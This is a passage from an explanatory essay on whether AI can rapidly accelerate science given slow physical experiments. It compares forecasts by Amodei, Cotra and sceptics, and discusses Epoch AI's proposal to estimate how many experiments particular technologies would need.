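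The forecast also depends on whether experiments run in parallel or in sequence. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, major discoveries are independent of one another and could be pursued in parallel, but that each still needs some "irreducible" number of attempts, which take time. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, but is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. The second forecast implies an average rate at least as high as the first, but the two views are consistent if unavoidable rounds of experiments take up most of the first few years, however many projects run at once.

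For drugs, he assumes about a year from start to finish and a few attempts. He cites the mRNA Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and argues that trials go faster when a treatment works very well. This argument has a statistical basis, since doubling the size of an effect cuts the number of patients needed to detect it to about a quarter. But even a large effect can take years to appear, for example if a drug prevents dementia only in patients who take it 20 years before symptoms begin.

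### Building better instruments

Some of Amodei's critics think biology needs better laboratory methods before it can make full use of more intelligence. McCarty (2024) writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that slow experiments are probably the field's greatest bottleneck. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Nobody can reliably predict whether a given plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so biologists have to test it.

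Many biologists hope to replace such trials with a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to experiment on. McCarty supports the idea but argues that building one will first require faster experiments and better measurements of real cells. Most current methods take snapshots and miss how a cell changes from moment to moment.

Better tools could loosen the limit by making each round of experiments shorter. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes or so, while *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt marsh bacterium, divides every 9.4 minutes. McCarty suggests that faster-growing bacteria, or methods that avoid bacteria altogether, could take a day or two off an experiment. But Amdahl's law also applies within a single experiment. If the whole procedure takes a week, saving a day or two makes it only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, because the other steps take as long as before.

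Tools can also make experiments cheaper, so a laboratory can run more at once. The price of synthetic DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020. At 10 cents, the DNA for a large protein of 1,000 amino acids costs $300, so testing a thousand designs costs $300,000 for the DNA alone. Another hundredfold drop would reduce that to $3,000. The price of reading a human genome has fallen even further, from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021.

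These examples show that instruments can improve by several orders of magnitude, but the improvements took people about two decades. An AI might be quicker, though it would need experiments to develop the instruments as well. If an instrument takes *B* years to build and makes experiments *q* times as fast, a programme of experiments that would have taken *T* years takes

*B* + *T*/*q*

If a new instrument takes two years to build and works five times as fast as the old equipment, a ten-year programme takes four years, including the time to build it. A one-year programme would take 2.2 years, so it would be better to use the old equipment. Instruments that many projects can share are therefore the most valuable, which supports Amodei's emphasis on general-purpose tools.

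McCarty doubts that AI will soon be able to do all the troubleshooting this work involves. He quotes the scientist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. People will have to stay in the laboratory unless robots can notice problems such as an unexpected oily film.

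### The fastest forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her AI forecasts, expects much faster change. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), she imagines a vast population of superhuman AI agents that keep developing more powerful successors. She thinks that within a year or two they would probably invent spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things with atomic precision).

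How plausible this is depends heavily on how long a round takes. The table shows how many consecutive rounds would fit into each forecast's timeframe.

| Forecast | Rounds of one day | Rounds of one month | Rounds of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 1 to 2 years | 365 to 730 | 12 to 24 | 1 or 2 |
| Amodei, 5 to 10 years | 1,825 to 3,650 | 60 to 120 | 5 to 10 |

Two years would allow almost 4,000 rounds at the Liverpool robot's pace, but only 24 at Ginkgo's. Cotra's forecast can therefore be right only if new technologies need few rounds or AI makes the rounds very short. Inventing the spacecraft cannot include a test flight to another star, because the nearest one is more than four light years away.

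In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, several readers argued that he overestimates the limits. One doubted that anyone could be confident that a bottleneck is unavoidable, when AI would devote more intellectual work to the problem than civilisation has spent on any topic so far. Another suggested that with human-like robots, AI could run experiments at least ten times as fast as it could by working through people, and that nanotechnology would then speed them further.

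The tenfold figure is plausible where people's work causes most of the delay. If a month-long round consists of one day of incubation and 29 days of handling and queuing, robots that cut the handling and queuing time to a tenth make the round 7.7 times as fast. If a 24-hour round consists of 20 hours of incubation and four of handling, the same robots make it only 1.2 times as fast. A weakness of the appeal to nanotechnology is that AI would first have to develop it with the slower methods.

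The number of experiments AI can run also depends on how many robots and laboratories have been built. *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how AI could expand physical production, predicts that this expansion will start later than the growth in AI's abilities and will be slower at first. AI would begin by directing human workers and only later run fully autonomous robot factories. If so, AI could run the fewest experiments in parallel in the first years, which matter most for Cotra's forecast.

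### Slower forecasts

Some sceptics accept that AI will think quickly but expect experiments on living things to remain slow. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* argues that neither simulations nor cells in a dish can show how a tumour affects distant organs before it spreads, so researchers still need animals that grow tumours. This argument depends on no faster substitute appearing. Amodei expects AI to develop better models of disease from cells, or even simulations, but researchers could trust these only after checking them against animals or patients. The two sides disagree partly about how many slow experiments those checks would take.

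In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to doubt that AI will speed up progress. They report that the number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while actual progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more research to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth. In their account, the main bottleneck is the attention of scientists, who cannot read everything and so keep returning to well-known work. Pressure to publish also discourages risky projects, which may yield only one paper after years of work.

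They also expect AI to produce more mistakes. Errors in the use of machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Of more than 400 papers on diagnosing Covid with AI, none led to a clinically useful tool. They worry that accurate predictions could keep a bad theory in use for longer, as happened when astronomers kept improving an Earth-centred model of the heavens.

This argument hardly depends on how long experiments take. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even free and instant experiments would not speed up science much, because scientists would not absorb the results. Their argument is strongest while people still read and judge research. An AI that could read every paper would not have the same shortage of attention, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help find errors. Attention also matters less for practical inventions, since a better battery works whether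 or not other scientists have read about it.

Their evidence that progress has slowed is suggestive but rests on imperfect measures. One measure counts a paper as "disruptive" if later papers cite it without citing its sources, and by that measure AlphaFold was not disruptive. They acknowledge that a slowdown relative to the effort put in is much clearer than an overall slowdown.

### How hard each technology is to develop

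All these forecasts depend on how many experiments a technology needs, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate this for a particular technology. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made this criticism in July 2026. The group finds it plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, but says very little research has examined the further claim that enough such AI could build almost anything within a couple of years.

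*From AGI to ASI* is an example of this imbalance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more and better chips with more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year, which would be a factor of ten billion over a decade. They say in a footnote that AI's means of interacting with the world will also matter greatly, but they leave forecasts about those means, including progress in robotics, outside the report's scope. They also warn that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and do not assume that it could cure ageing or build swarms of microscopic robots.

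Epoch AI proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

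Engineers have long done something similar without the assumptions about AI. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to argue that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space but gunpowder could not. The equation relates the rocket's gain in speed, Δ*v*, to the speed of its exhaust, *v*:

Δ*v* = *v* ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching orbit takes a Δ*v* of roughly 9.4 kilometres per second. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust moves at about 4.4 kilometres per second, a rocket must weigh 8.5 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at about 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is some 12,000. Tsiolkovsky could use his equation to rule out a whole class of rockets without building one. But the first rocket did not reach space until 41 years later, and he could not have used the equation to predict how many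 would explode before then. Epoch AI also admits that it chose successful examples, and that a full list of such predictions might look much worse.

Another objection is that people cannot predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI replies that people can start with a weaker assumption, such as a billion AI workers that each match the best human experts. If those workers could develop nanotechnology within a few years, more intelligent ones could too. This gives an upper limit on the time needed but no lower limit, because a more intelligent AI might find a route that needs fewer experiments.

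Epoch AI could think of only one public example of the kind of analysis it wants, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks. More energy and more robots would allow more experiments to run in parallel. But the doubling time measures how fast robots could copy a working system, not how many prototypes would fail before the first one worked.

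The procedure could include experiments, for example in developing a drug that makes mice live 50 per cent longer. If AI thinks instantly and has unlimited mice, but a full test takes three years and it needs three rounds to find the right drug, development takes nine years. If a blood test could predict lifespan after three months, the three rounds would take nine months, and a final full test would bring the total to three years and nine months. Someone would first have to show that the blood test works, which might take days if stored samples from earlier studies were enough, but would otherwise take another three-year experiment.
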